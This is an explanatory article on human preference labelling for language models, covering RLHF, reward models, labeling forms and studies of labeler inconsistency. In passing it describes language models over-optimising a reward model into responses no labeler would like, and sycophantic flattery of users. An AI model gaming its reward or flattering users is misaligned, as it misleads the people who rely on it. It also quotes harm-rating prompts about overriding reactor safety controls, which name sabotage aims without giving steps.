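# Human preference labelling for language models: what labelers judge and why the judgments are hard

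## How labelers' judgments train a language model

In human preference labelling, people judge what a language model writes so that its developer can train the model on their judgments. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This training alone does not make an assistant, because the model may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, both of which occur in the text it learned from. Preference labelling adds a record of which continuations people find better, built from many thousands of small decisions.

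Labelers, also called annotators, raters, evaluators or contractors, make these decisions. Some are paid and some volunteer. A labeler reads a prompt (what the user wrote to the model) and one or more responses (what the model wrote back). A preference label is a judgment that one response is better than another, and it may include how much better, such as "slightly" or "much". A rating is a score for a single response on a scale, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5. A tag marks a text as having some quality, such as hate speech or sarcasm. Labelers usually work from a guideline, the developer's written instructions on how to judge.

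The best-known way of training on such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) described RLHF models that wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a general assistant and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

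### From a ranking to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Before comparing any responses, labelers wrote the response they thought a good assistant would give to each of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate what they wrote. The resulting model at least responded in the right manner.

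Next, the model generated several responses to the same prompt, and a labeler ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference labels because each ranking covers every pair of responses, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. This part of the data had about 33,000 prompts, which gave the researchers between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

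Those pairs are far from independent, though. A response ranked last out of nine loses eight comparisons because of one person's reading. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate observation, the model being trained fitted the comparisons it had seen and did worse on new ones, all within a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together as a single training item.

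The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for responses that labelers would tend to prefer. The reward model stands in for the labelers during the last stage of training, because forty people cannot read every response the language model produces, and the reward model can score each one in a moment.

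In that last stage, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the language model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with another prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, none with human labels, so the labelers' preferences affected the language model here only through the reward model's scores.

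This creates an obvious danger. The reward model is a rough copy of the labelers' taste, and it is most reliable on responses like the ones they read. A language model that training pushes hard towards high scores can drift into responses that score very well and that no labeler would have liked. So the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

penalty = β × log(probability of the response now / probability of the response before this stage)

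The "before" model is the one that imitated the labelers' own writing, and β is a number the developer picks to set how strongly departures from that model are penalized. If training has made a response eight times as likely as it was, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08β. The language model can still move towards responses that score well, but the penalty grows as it moves further from the "before" model.

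The industry took up the method because of its results. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to "human values" at large. Customers wrote most of the prompts, so labelers had to infer from the text alone what a customer wanted.

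### The formula that turns choices into scores

A labeler only picks which of two responses is better, but the reward model has to give each response a numerical score. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for ranking things by paired comparisons, to turn the choices into scores. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley-Terry model as the standard basis for a reward model.

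The starting assumption is that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths that must stay positive are awkward for a network to output, so developers write each one as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p = exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives the usual form:

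P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a labeler who sees both responses picks A. The scores r_A and r_B are the reward model's outputs for the two responses to the same prompt, and can be any number, including negative ones. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. It rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

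Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Labels that contradict the current scores change the model most. Suppose a labeler chose A, but the model currently scores A at 1 and B at 2. The formula gives that choice a probability of only 27%, so the error is large (the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.31), and training raises A's score and lowers B's substantially. If the scores had been 3 for A and 0 for B, the choice would have had a probability of 95% and an error of 0.05, and training would have changed the scores very little.

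In this formula, only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scale so that their labelers' own written responses averaged 0.

The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A's score is 2 higher than C's, and A must beat C 88% of the time. If labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they notice a different quality in each pair, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

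The formula also has no separate term for disagreement. If seven labelers out of ten choose A, the best-fitting lead is 0.85, whether all ten found the choice close and wavered or seven were sure of A and three were just as sure of B. The 2025 book calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair as long as one remembers that it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

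### What a labeler fills in

Companies seldom publish the forms their labelers use, but OpenAssistant did. It was a volunteer project under the German non-profit LAION to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues released its data in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). More than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, or nearly three ratings per message.

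Volunteers wrote both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies in most conversations, and other volunteers then judged what they had written. A prompt, its various replies and all later follow-ups formed a branching tree, and about 11,000 trees were completed. Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the website assign one.

In one of those tasks, volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message. LAION's *Guidelines* told them to read every reply, to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to disregard length and their own opinions. They were to mark a reply down if it lacked a needed warning, if poor formatting made it hard to read, or if padding buried the requested information. They were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct one and above an incorrect one. Since several people might rank the same replies differently, Kilcher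 and colleagues merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts the most lopsided pairwise results first and drops any later result that would contradict them.

In another task the volunteer judged one message alone, through yes/no questions and five-point scales.

| Item on the form | Answer | What the volunteer had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | yes/no | Is the text unrelated to the conversation? |
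| Bad reply | yes/no | Does it fail to engage with the request, ignore relevant parts of it, or contain errors? |
| Not target language | yes/no | Is it in the wrong language, without the user having asked for that? |
| Not appropriate | yes/no | Does a user's prompt lack a clear request? |
| Contains PII | yes/no | Does it hold non-public information that could identify a private person? |
| Hate speech | yes/no | Is there prejudice against a group with legal protection in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country? |
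| Sexual content | yes/no | Does it contain or request sexually explicit material? |
| Low quality / High quality | 5 points | How well does it follow the guidelines? |
| Rude / Polite | 5 points | How polite is it towards the person addressed? |
| Violent / Harmless | 5 points | Does it describe, glorify, encourage or play down violence? |
| Ordinary / Creative | 5 points | Is the question unusual, or the approach to it? |
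| Serious / Humorous | 5 points | Does it contain sarcasm, wordplay or other humour? |

Some of these judgments take a second, such as whether a message is in Spanish, for anyone who reads the language. The hate-speech item is harder because it depends on the anti-discrimination law of up to four countries, which few volunteers are likely to have looked up. "Harmless" on this form means free of violence, so a calm, polite reply that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine could get full marks for harmlessness and would have to lose marks under "quality" instead.

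The "Serious/Humorous" scale is odder. LAION explains it with a yes/no question, but volunteers had to answer on a five-point scale: "Does the message contain sarcasm, a play on words or other humorous embellishments?" It is unclear, for example, whether a long, sober reply with one pun should get a 2. Bitter sarcasm may not be funny, but the wording still places it towards the humorous end. Sarcasm is hard to recognise in writing, and even when volunteers recognised it, they had to record it on the same scale as puns and jokes, so a developer could not later use the scores to pick out the sarcastic replies.

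Who the volunteers were also matters, because a reward model fitted to their rankings learns what they liked, much as InstructGPT's learned what 40 contractors liked. Most of the collection is in English or Spanish, and a small group of very active volunteers supplied a large share of it. Most of the 270 who answered a survey were men.

### The same work in 2026

OpenAI still has people reading responses. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported from leaked OpenAI documents on a programme known internally as Project Lily. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to work through real conversations that users have had with ChatGPT. For each task, the contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses.

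The middle stage has no counterpart in OpenAssistant's ranking task. In this stage, the labeler must settle on one reading of the prompt before judging any response, which leaves a record of that reading. If two labelers rate a response differently, a reviewer can check whether they disagreed about the response or about what the prompt meant. The critique helps in a similar way by recording the labeler's reasons, which a ranking alone leaves out.

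Labelers on Project Lily sometimes see more than the prompt. Above it, the dashboard may show a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. The dashboard does not show usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a filter meant to remove personal details, though it says the filter can miss some. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, noted that Anthropic also has people review chats from users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

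Since InstructGPT, developers have added other training signals to human labels. For some tasks, a program checks the model's answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against a set of tests, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists such "verifier-based objectives" alongside rewards from preferences. For other tasks, a second language model acts as the judge. It receives written principles and two responses, and its choice serves as the preference label. Anthropic published an early version of this method in 2022 under the name constitutional AI, with a model supplying the labels for harmlessness and people still supplying those for helpfulness. Labels from an AI judge can go into the same Bradley-Terry formula as labels from a person. They cost less, but their quality depends on the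 judge, so developers still need some human labels to check whether the judge's choices match people's.

Human labelers are left mostly with judgments that no test suite can make. The Project Lily guide that Cox quotes describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Labelers have to decide how much warmth is appropriate for each request, including a question about a tax form. Cox also found contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (that is, to flatter users less and agree with them less readily at the expense of accuracy or candour) and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

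People also write the prompts. Digital Today, citing an April 2026 Business Insider story, described a project in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers drew on their work experience, in fields from livestock farming to civil aviation, to write prompts as if asking a colleague for real work. The total workforce is larger. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI had "thousands and thousands" of contractors, and that several were fired for using AI to do their work.

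### Measuring whether labelers agree

When two labelers give the same response different labels, at least one label reflects something other than the response, whether a mistake, a different reading of the guideline, or a different taste. Researchers therefore give some items to more than one labeler and, most simply, calculate the agreement rate, the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rate of 72.6% for the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% for a separate group hired without a screening test.

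An agreement rate can make labelers seem more consistent than they are. Suppose two labelers check the same 100 replies for toxicity. Each tags 10 as toxic, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 90% of the replies, even though each labeler tagged only half of the replies that the other found toxic.

| | Second labeler: toxic | Second labeler: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First labeler: toxic** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
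| **First labeler: not toxic** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two labelers agree that 5 replies are toxic and 85 are harmless, so their agreement rate is 90%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from replies that neither of them thought toxic. Of the 15 replies that at least one of them thought toxic, they agree on only 5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement the two would have reached by chance, had each handed out the same number of tags at random:

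kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which comes from the totals. Two labelers who each tag a random tenth of the replies as toxic would both say "toxic" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of them and both say "not toxic" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. The numerator is then 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

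A third labeler, who marks every reply as non-toxic without reading it, shows why the correction is useful. This labeler also agrees with the first on 90% of the replies, but expected agreement is now 0.90 as well, so kappa is 0.

Kappa also makes it easier to compare different kinds of labelling. When labelers choose between two responses, with no ties and each side winning about half the time, chance alone gives 50% agreement. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. So 73% agreement on preferences and 90% agreement on toxic tags can reflect nearly the same level of agreement beyond chance.

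Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If our two labelers had each tagged 50 replies in a batch of 100 and overlapped on 45, they would again have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. A low kappa on a rare quality is therefore partly due to its rarity, and it is best to look at the agreement rate, kappa and the share of tagged items together. (For more than two labelers, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows whether the labels are correct, since two labelers may agree because both took a sarcastic compliment at face value.

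Disagreement also limits what the reward model can learn. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the remaining group. Labelers agreed with each other about as often.

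## Preference: what a choice between two responses expresses

A preference label records which response a labeler picked and perhaps how strongly they preferred it, but not what question the labeler was answering when they chose. Suppose a user writes that their landlord wants them out by Friday and asks whether that is legal. Response A is short and dry. It says that landlords usually need to give written notice and get a court order, that the law varies from place to place, and that the user should call a local tenants' advice line today. Response B is long and sympathetic. It explains notice periods and drafts a letter for the user to send tonight, but doesn't mention that the law varies. The developer's guideline requires that warning in every answer to a legal question.

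| What the labeler reports | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Own taste | Likes short answers and finds the sympathy cloying | A slightly better |
| A guess at what the user would want | Someone facing eviction on Friday needs a letter to send | B much better |
| A verdict under the guideline | B leaves out the required warning | A much better |
| An answer given only because the form demands one | Has no view, and A is on the left | A slightly better |

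Three of these labelers choose A, and all three labels raise A's score. But the lesson for the next prompt could be to write shorter answers or to mention local law, or there may be no lesson. The strength of the label doesn't show which is right, because the labeler who mildly prefers brevity and the labeler with no view produce the same record.

Instructions could say which of these a labeler should report, but they often don't. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a developer can give labelers. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether a claim is true or what the public finds offensive. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the population. Following personal taste is a mistake in the first role but part of the job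 in the last.

Coyne points out that Ouyang and colleagues said they aimed to align InstructGPT to the researchers' preferences, but told labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One labeler may then apply what they think is company policy while another applies their own view. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why labelers agree so little.

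Instructions that ask for one kind of judgment can also allow another. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) asked labelers to pick the response that an assigned famous person would prefer. If both responses seemed similar, labelers could pick the one that answered the prompt better. A label might therefore express a guess about the famous person's preference or the labeler's own judgment of quality.

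Guessing what a stranger wants is also hard. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported for their own posts with the emotions outsiders read into them. Cohen's kappa between the two ranged from 0 to 0.45. Emotions are not preferences, but a labeler guessing what a user wanted works from much the same evidence, a piece of text.

### The argument behind RLHF

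Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the assumptions that a developer makes when training on preference labels:

1. People have preferences over the responses they judge.
2. The labelling task captures those preferences.
3. When people disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal.

Most critics of RLHF have attacked the third premise, arguing that people with different values should not be averaged into one. Ghafouri and colleagues attack the first two. If a labeler had no preference, averaging cannot recover one, and a model personalised to that labeler would have no preference to fit. They accept that the premises hold for many easy comparisons, where one response is clearly better, but are concerned about judgments involving values, vague criteria and unfamiliar subjects.

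In their notation, θ is a labeler's preference on a pair of responses: 1 for A, 0 for B, and ∅ for no preference. The developer never sees θ, only an answer r(x, c), where x is the pair and c covers the circumstances, such as the wording of the question, the order of the responses and the time of day. The developer usually collects one answer per labeler and pair, and treats it as θ. But a labeler who chooses A may prefer it (θ = 1), or may have no preference (θ = ∅) and have simply clicked the left-hand button.

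We can tell them apart by asking the labeler again under a different c: some days later, with the question reworded, or with the responses swapped. If the labeler has a preference and the task captures it, the answers should match. If they don't, at least one of the first two premises is false for that labeler and pair.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers met this problem decades before there were language models to train. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that the same people's answers to the same political question on different occasions often correlated only weakly. On one issue, he could explain the pattern by assuming that a core of people held a fixed opinion and everybody else answered at random.

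A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later work in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, as one would expect if many people had been answering only because they had to.

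The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The construction of preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult, so they build one when asked, from whatever considerations stand out. The best evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic had studied with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971. People would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. A preference that already existed should not depend on whether people are asked to choose or to set a price. For the same reason, labelers might choose one response in a side-by-side comparison but give it the lower rating when they score each response alone.

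Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still gives some information about the labeler's values. A labeler who picks the landlord letter because Friday is close does care about urgency, even if they might have picked the other response on a day when the missing legal warning stood out.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for constructed preferences in the labelling task itself. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then saw a different answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

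This is good evidence that people make up reasons after the fact, but weaker evidence that their choices were arbitrary. Participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, so some may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some explanations fitted the original choice even though the participant hadn't reported a swap.

People may also have firm preferences but understand the question differently. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may give the same answer every time, so asking again would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing labelers about how they interpret the word and testing statistically whether a question works the same way for different groups.

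### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these failures in real data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw up to four short answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

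PRISM is a good dataset for studying whether a labeler's score reflects a preference, because it mostly removes other difficulties. The labelers were also the users, so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted, and they had no guideline to follow on what makes a response good.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where one person had scored nearly the same material at least 15 points apart. They narrowed these to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted them by the kind of failure they thought most likely.

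| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact (a slip or confusion about the task) | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

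The greeting is a striking case, but the table can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers sorted the cases largely by content. They asked whether they could imagine anyone holding a stable preference about such an exchange. That rule made it almost inevitable that all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, would be classed as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what people were thinking, and that others might sort borderline cases differently.

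They also looked only at cases with a large gap. Kirk and colleagues had examined 44 sets (by coincidence the same number) in which the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt, whatever the gap. The median difference was 1 point and the mean 5.8. When different people scored the same exchange, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a PRISM score usually reflects something stable about the person who gave it, at least over a short time.

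The slider itself may account for some of the 44 inconsistent cases. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider sits if nobody moves it. Several of the published examples pair a 50 with something else: a reply to a thank-you message got 100 and 50, and a muddled reply to a request for a story also got 100 and 50. After the opening turn, participants rated two answers from one model together, and sometimes the two must have been word for word the same. A person who rated one copy and ignored the other would leave exactly this trace. If so, the scores show a quirk of the form, and no opinion changed between occasions. (The 10 and the 100 for "Hello" would still need explaining.)

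Ghafouri and colleagues give one misleading figure for PRISM. They report that 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but also that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. Both could be true if a few people contributed most of the pairs and were mostly consistent. However, in the appendix, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent, so the median very probably comes from this much larger pool.

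Judging by its size, the larger pool seems to consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 7,990 opening turns in PRISM with at least two answers. Based on totals from Kirk and colleagues, the opening turns hold about 30,000 answers, which form between 42,000 and 44,000 pairs. People are supposed to score different answers differently, so 56.4% is not a useful measure of inconsistency. The 19.9% figure is better, although only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

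### The same request in other words

The other dataset, PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), can be used to test the effect of wording. In it, 100 people rated each of 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. They rated prompts rather than choosing between responses, but the ratings rest on the same premises. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs.

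The researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in three of the seven pairs. For these pairs, a person's harm ratings for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases (47 of 281). One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but in 7.9% of cases a person rated that prompt as less harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

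It is hard to see how someone with a settled view of harm could rate the second reactor prompt 0. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and there is some reason to doubt those judgments. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, graded from benign to unambiguously harmful, so similar prompts may have been written to differ in harm. Participants gave the two reactor prompts average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, perhaps because maximising power sounded less like sabotage than ignoring alarms. Some of the 16.7% may therefore reflect real differences in meaning, but seven pairs are too few to say how much.

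Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent people change the overall verdict. They measured inconsistency like this:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within one harm theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of, say, privacy prompts vary as much as a random sample of their ratings would. When the researchers split people at the median ratio, the half with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. In simulations that took the majority verdict of five people at a time, removing the half with higher ratios reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, according to the paper's main text.

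The appendix gives different numbers. Out of 150 prompts, 17 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure may count both.

The ratio itself is a bigger problem. Suppose one person rates every prompt about weapons at 90, while another gives 10 to a history question about weapons and 95 to a request for building instructions. The second person has higher variance within the theme and so tends to count as less consistent, despite arguably reading more carefully. PluriHarms mixes mild and severe prompts by design, so this is likely to happen often. The simulation shows that a developer who keeps one half of the pool gets a stricter model than one who keeps the other half, but it doesn't show that the people removed had no real opinions.

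### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a more direct test, in which the labelers were the users themselves, as in PRISM. They supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, they compared two responses, one written with access to facts about them and one without, and said which they would prefer to receive. They could answer that one was "much" or "slightly" better, or that the two were about the same.

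Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). A language model had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially. In some of the other 24 comparisons, participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

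With only ten people, the gap between 74% and 59% could be chance. But it is in the expected direction, and the researchers trusted it enough to test their reward model only on "much better" pairs. People here matched their own earlier choices 68% of the time, no more often than InstructGPT's labelers matched each other (72.6%), though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

A repeat rate of 68% is consistent with very different shares of non-attitudes, so it doesn't imply that about a third of the choices were non-attitudes. Suppose people have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They will repeat all of the firm choices and half of the random ones, which makes 36% + 32% = 68%. Suppose instead that they never choose at random, but lean towards one response in every pair and pick it 80% of the time. The chance of the same choice twice is 0.8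 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 68%.

Nearly two thirds of the labels are non-attitudes in the first case, and none are in the second. Showing every pair a third time would not tell the two cases apart, because in both, labelers would make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a steady lean, as in the second case, is a weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry formula represents such a lean well, with an 80% lean corresponding to a score difference of about 1.4.

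### Inattention, noise and averages

The simplest objection is that some people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content, which carelessness would not explain. This reply is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for the PRISM cases with a score of exactly 50. Few people would read two reactor prompts so carelessly that they gave one 100 and the other 0, but the PRISM cases look very much like inattention, or like a sensible refusal to rate the same text twice. Careless labels and non-attitudes are equally useless for training. A developer can reduce the first by screening out careless people, and should avoid the second by leaving out prompts that nobody has a view on, such as a greeting.

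A more technical objection is that statisticians already have models for noisy answers, with separate error rates for each labeler and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that three kinds of answer need different treatment: a developer should discard non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences with caution and fix the questions that produced misreadings. A richer model could in principle include all three, but it would need data that can tell them apart, and most preference datasets have only one answer per person and pair. The objection therefore supports their main recommendation, which is to repeat some items. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents a label would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

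The last objection, that errors average out over many thousands of labels, holds only for random errors, and only in part. If 36% of labelers firmly prefer A and the rest choose at random, A still wins 68% to 32%. The reward model learns the right order, but it also learns that the choice was close, even though everyone with an opinion agreed. Labelers without an opinion also may not choose at random. If they tend to pick the left-hand or the longer response, more labels teach the model that habit more precisely. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about any error that depends on the conditions of the task.

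Wu tested how much it matters which labels are wrong by reversing some in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and training reward models on them. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the smaller of two models still predicted more than 61% of choices correctly. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners also left most of the signal intact, but reversing the 30% that were closest calls nearly destroyed it. Labelers probably waver most on close calls, so their errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones. However, the experiment exaggerates the danger, because a labeler who guesses on a close call gets it backwards only half the time, and Wu reversed every one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent labels would produce a better reward model.

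## Helpfulness: working out what the user wanted

A labeler with firm, stable preferences can still choose badly, because the response is usually for someone else. Developers therefore ask labelers to judge helpfulness, or how well a response does what the user asked and serves the intention behind the request. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers that this includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". For example, if a user asks "Do you know how to turn a PDF into a Word file?", the response "Yes" answers the literal question but doesn't explain how to convert the file.

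Nvidia used a similar definition for HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses. The guideline's helpfulness scale, published in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), runs from 0, for a response that completely misses what the user wanted, to 4, for one that fits "the spirit of what the prompt was asking for".

Labelers scored correctness separately from helpfulness, and one of the guideline's examples shows why. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". One response is "No", and the other is a full sentence saying the same thing. Both get 4 for correctness, but the full sentence gets only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user asked for one word. The example also shows that helpfulness differs from politeness and from the labeler's own taste. The bare "No" is curt but still gets full marks, and a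 labeler who finds one-word answers irritating should still give it a 4.

Labelers find these distinctions hard to keep. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean either score could be calculated exactly from the other. This is partly because the guideline counts completeness as part of correctness and gives 0 to a response that attempts the wrong task. Some of the overlap may also be a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the score for each quality. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect when outsiders rated chatbots that make recommendations.

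### Judging for a stranger

InstructGPT's labelers had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and it was often short. Half of the prompts in their ranking data had 64 tokens or fewer (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), and a quarter had 20 or fewer. Labelers marked about 8% of these prompts as ambiguous and could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues' example prompts include "start with where" and one consisting of "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times.

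A librarian would answer either of these with a clarifying question, but the labeler can't ask the user anything. HelpSteer2's guideline says, however, that the best response may sometimes be one that asks the user to clarify.

Most prompts make sense but leave a lot open. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A response about antioxidants and alertness may be a good answer for a healthy reader but a bad one for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, allowing more than one category per query. Only 1.9% were ambiguous in the way "What is a transformer?" is, but 18% lacked essential information and 76% were open-ended, with many possible answers.

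Labelers usually have more trouble working out who is asking than what the words mean. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" is a clear question, but a school pupil and a medical student need different answers. The labeler has to guess how much the user knows, why they want the answer and how much they are willing to read.

### "Pretend you are a postgresql server"

This prompt comes from HelpSteer2, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of an underspecified task. PostgreSQL is a database program that people use by typing commands, and `postgres=#` typically appears on the screen when the program is ready for the next command.

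One response describes itself as a PostgreSQL server designed to be robust and scalable. The other agrees to pretend to be one, prints `postgres=#` and asks "Now what?"

Someone writing a lesson in which the parts of a computer introduce themselves would want the description. Someone who wants to practise database commands without installing anything would want the imitation, and would expect the model to answer their next command as the database would. "Pretend" can mean either, because an actor can pretend by talking about the character or behaving like it.

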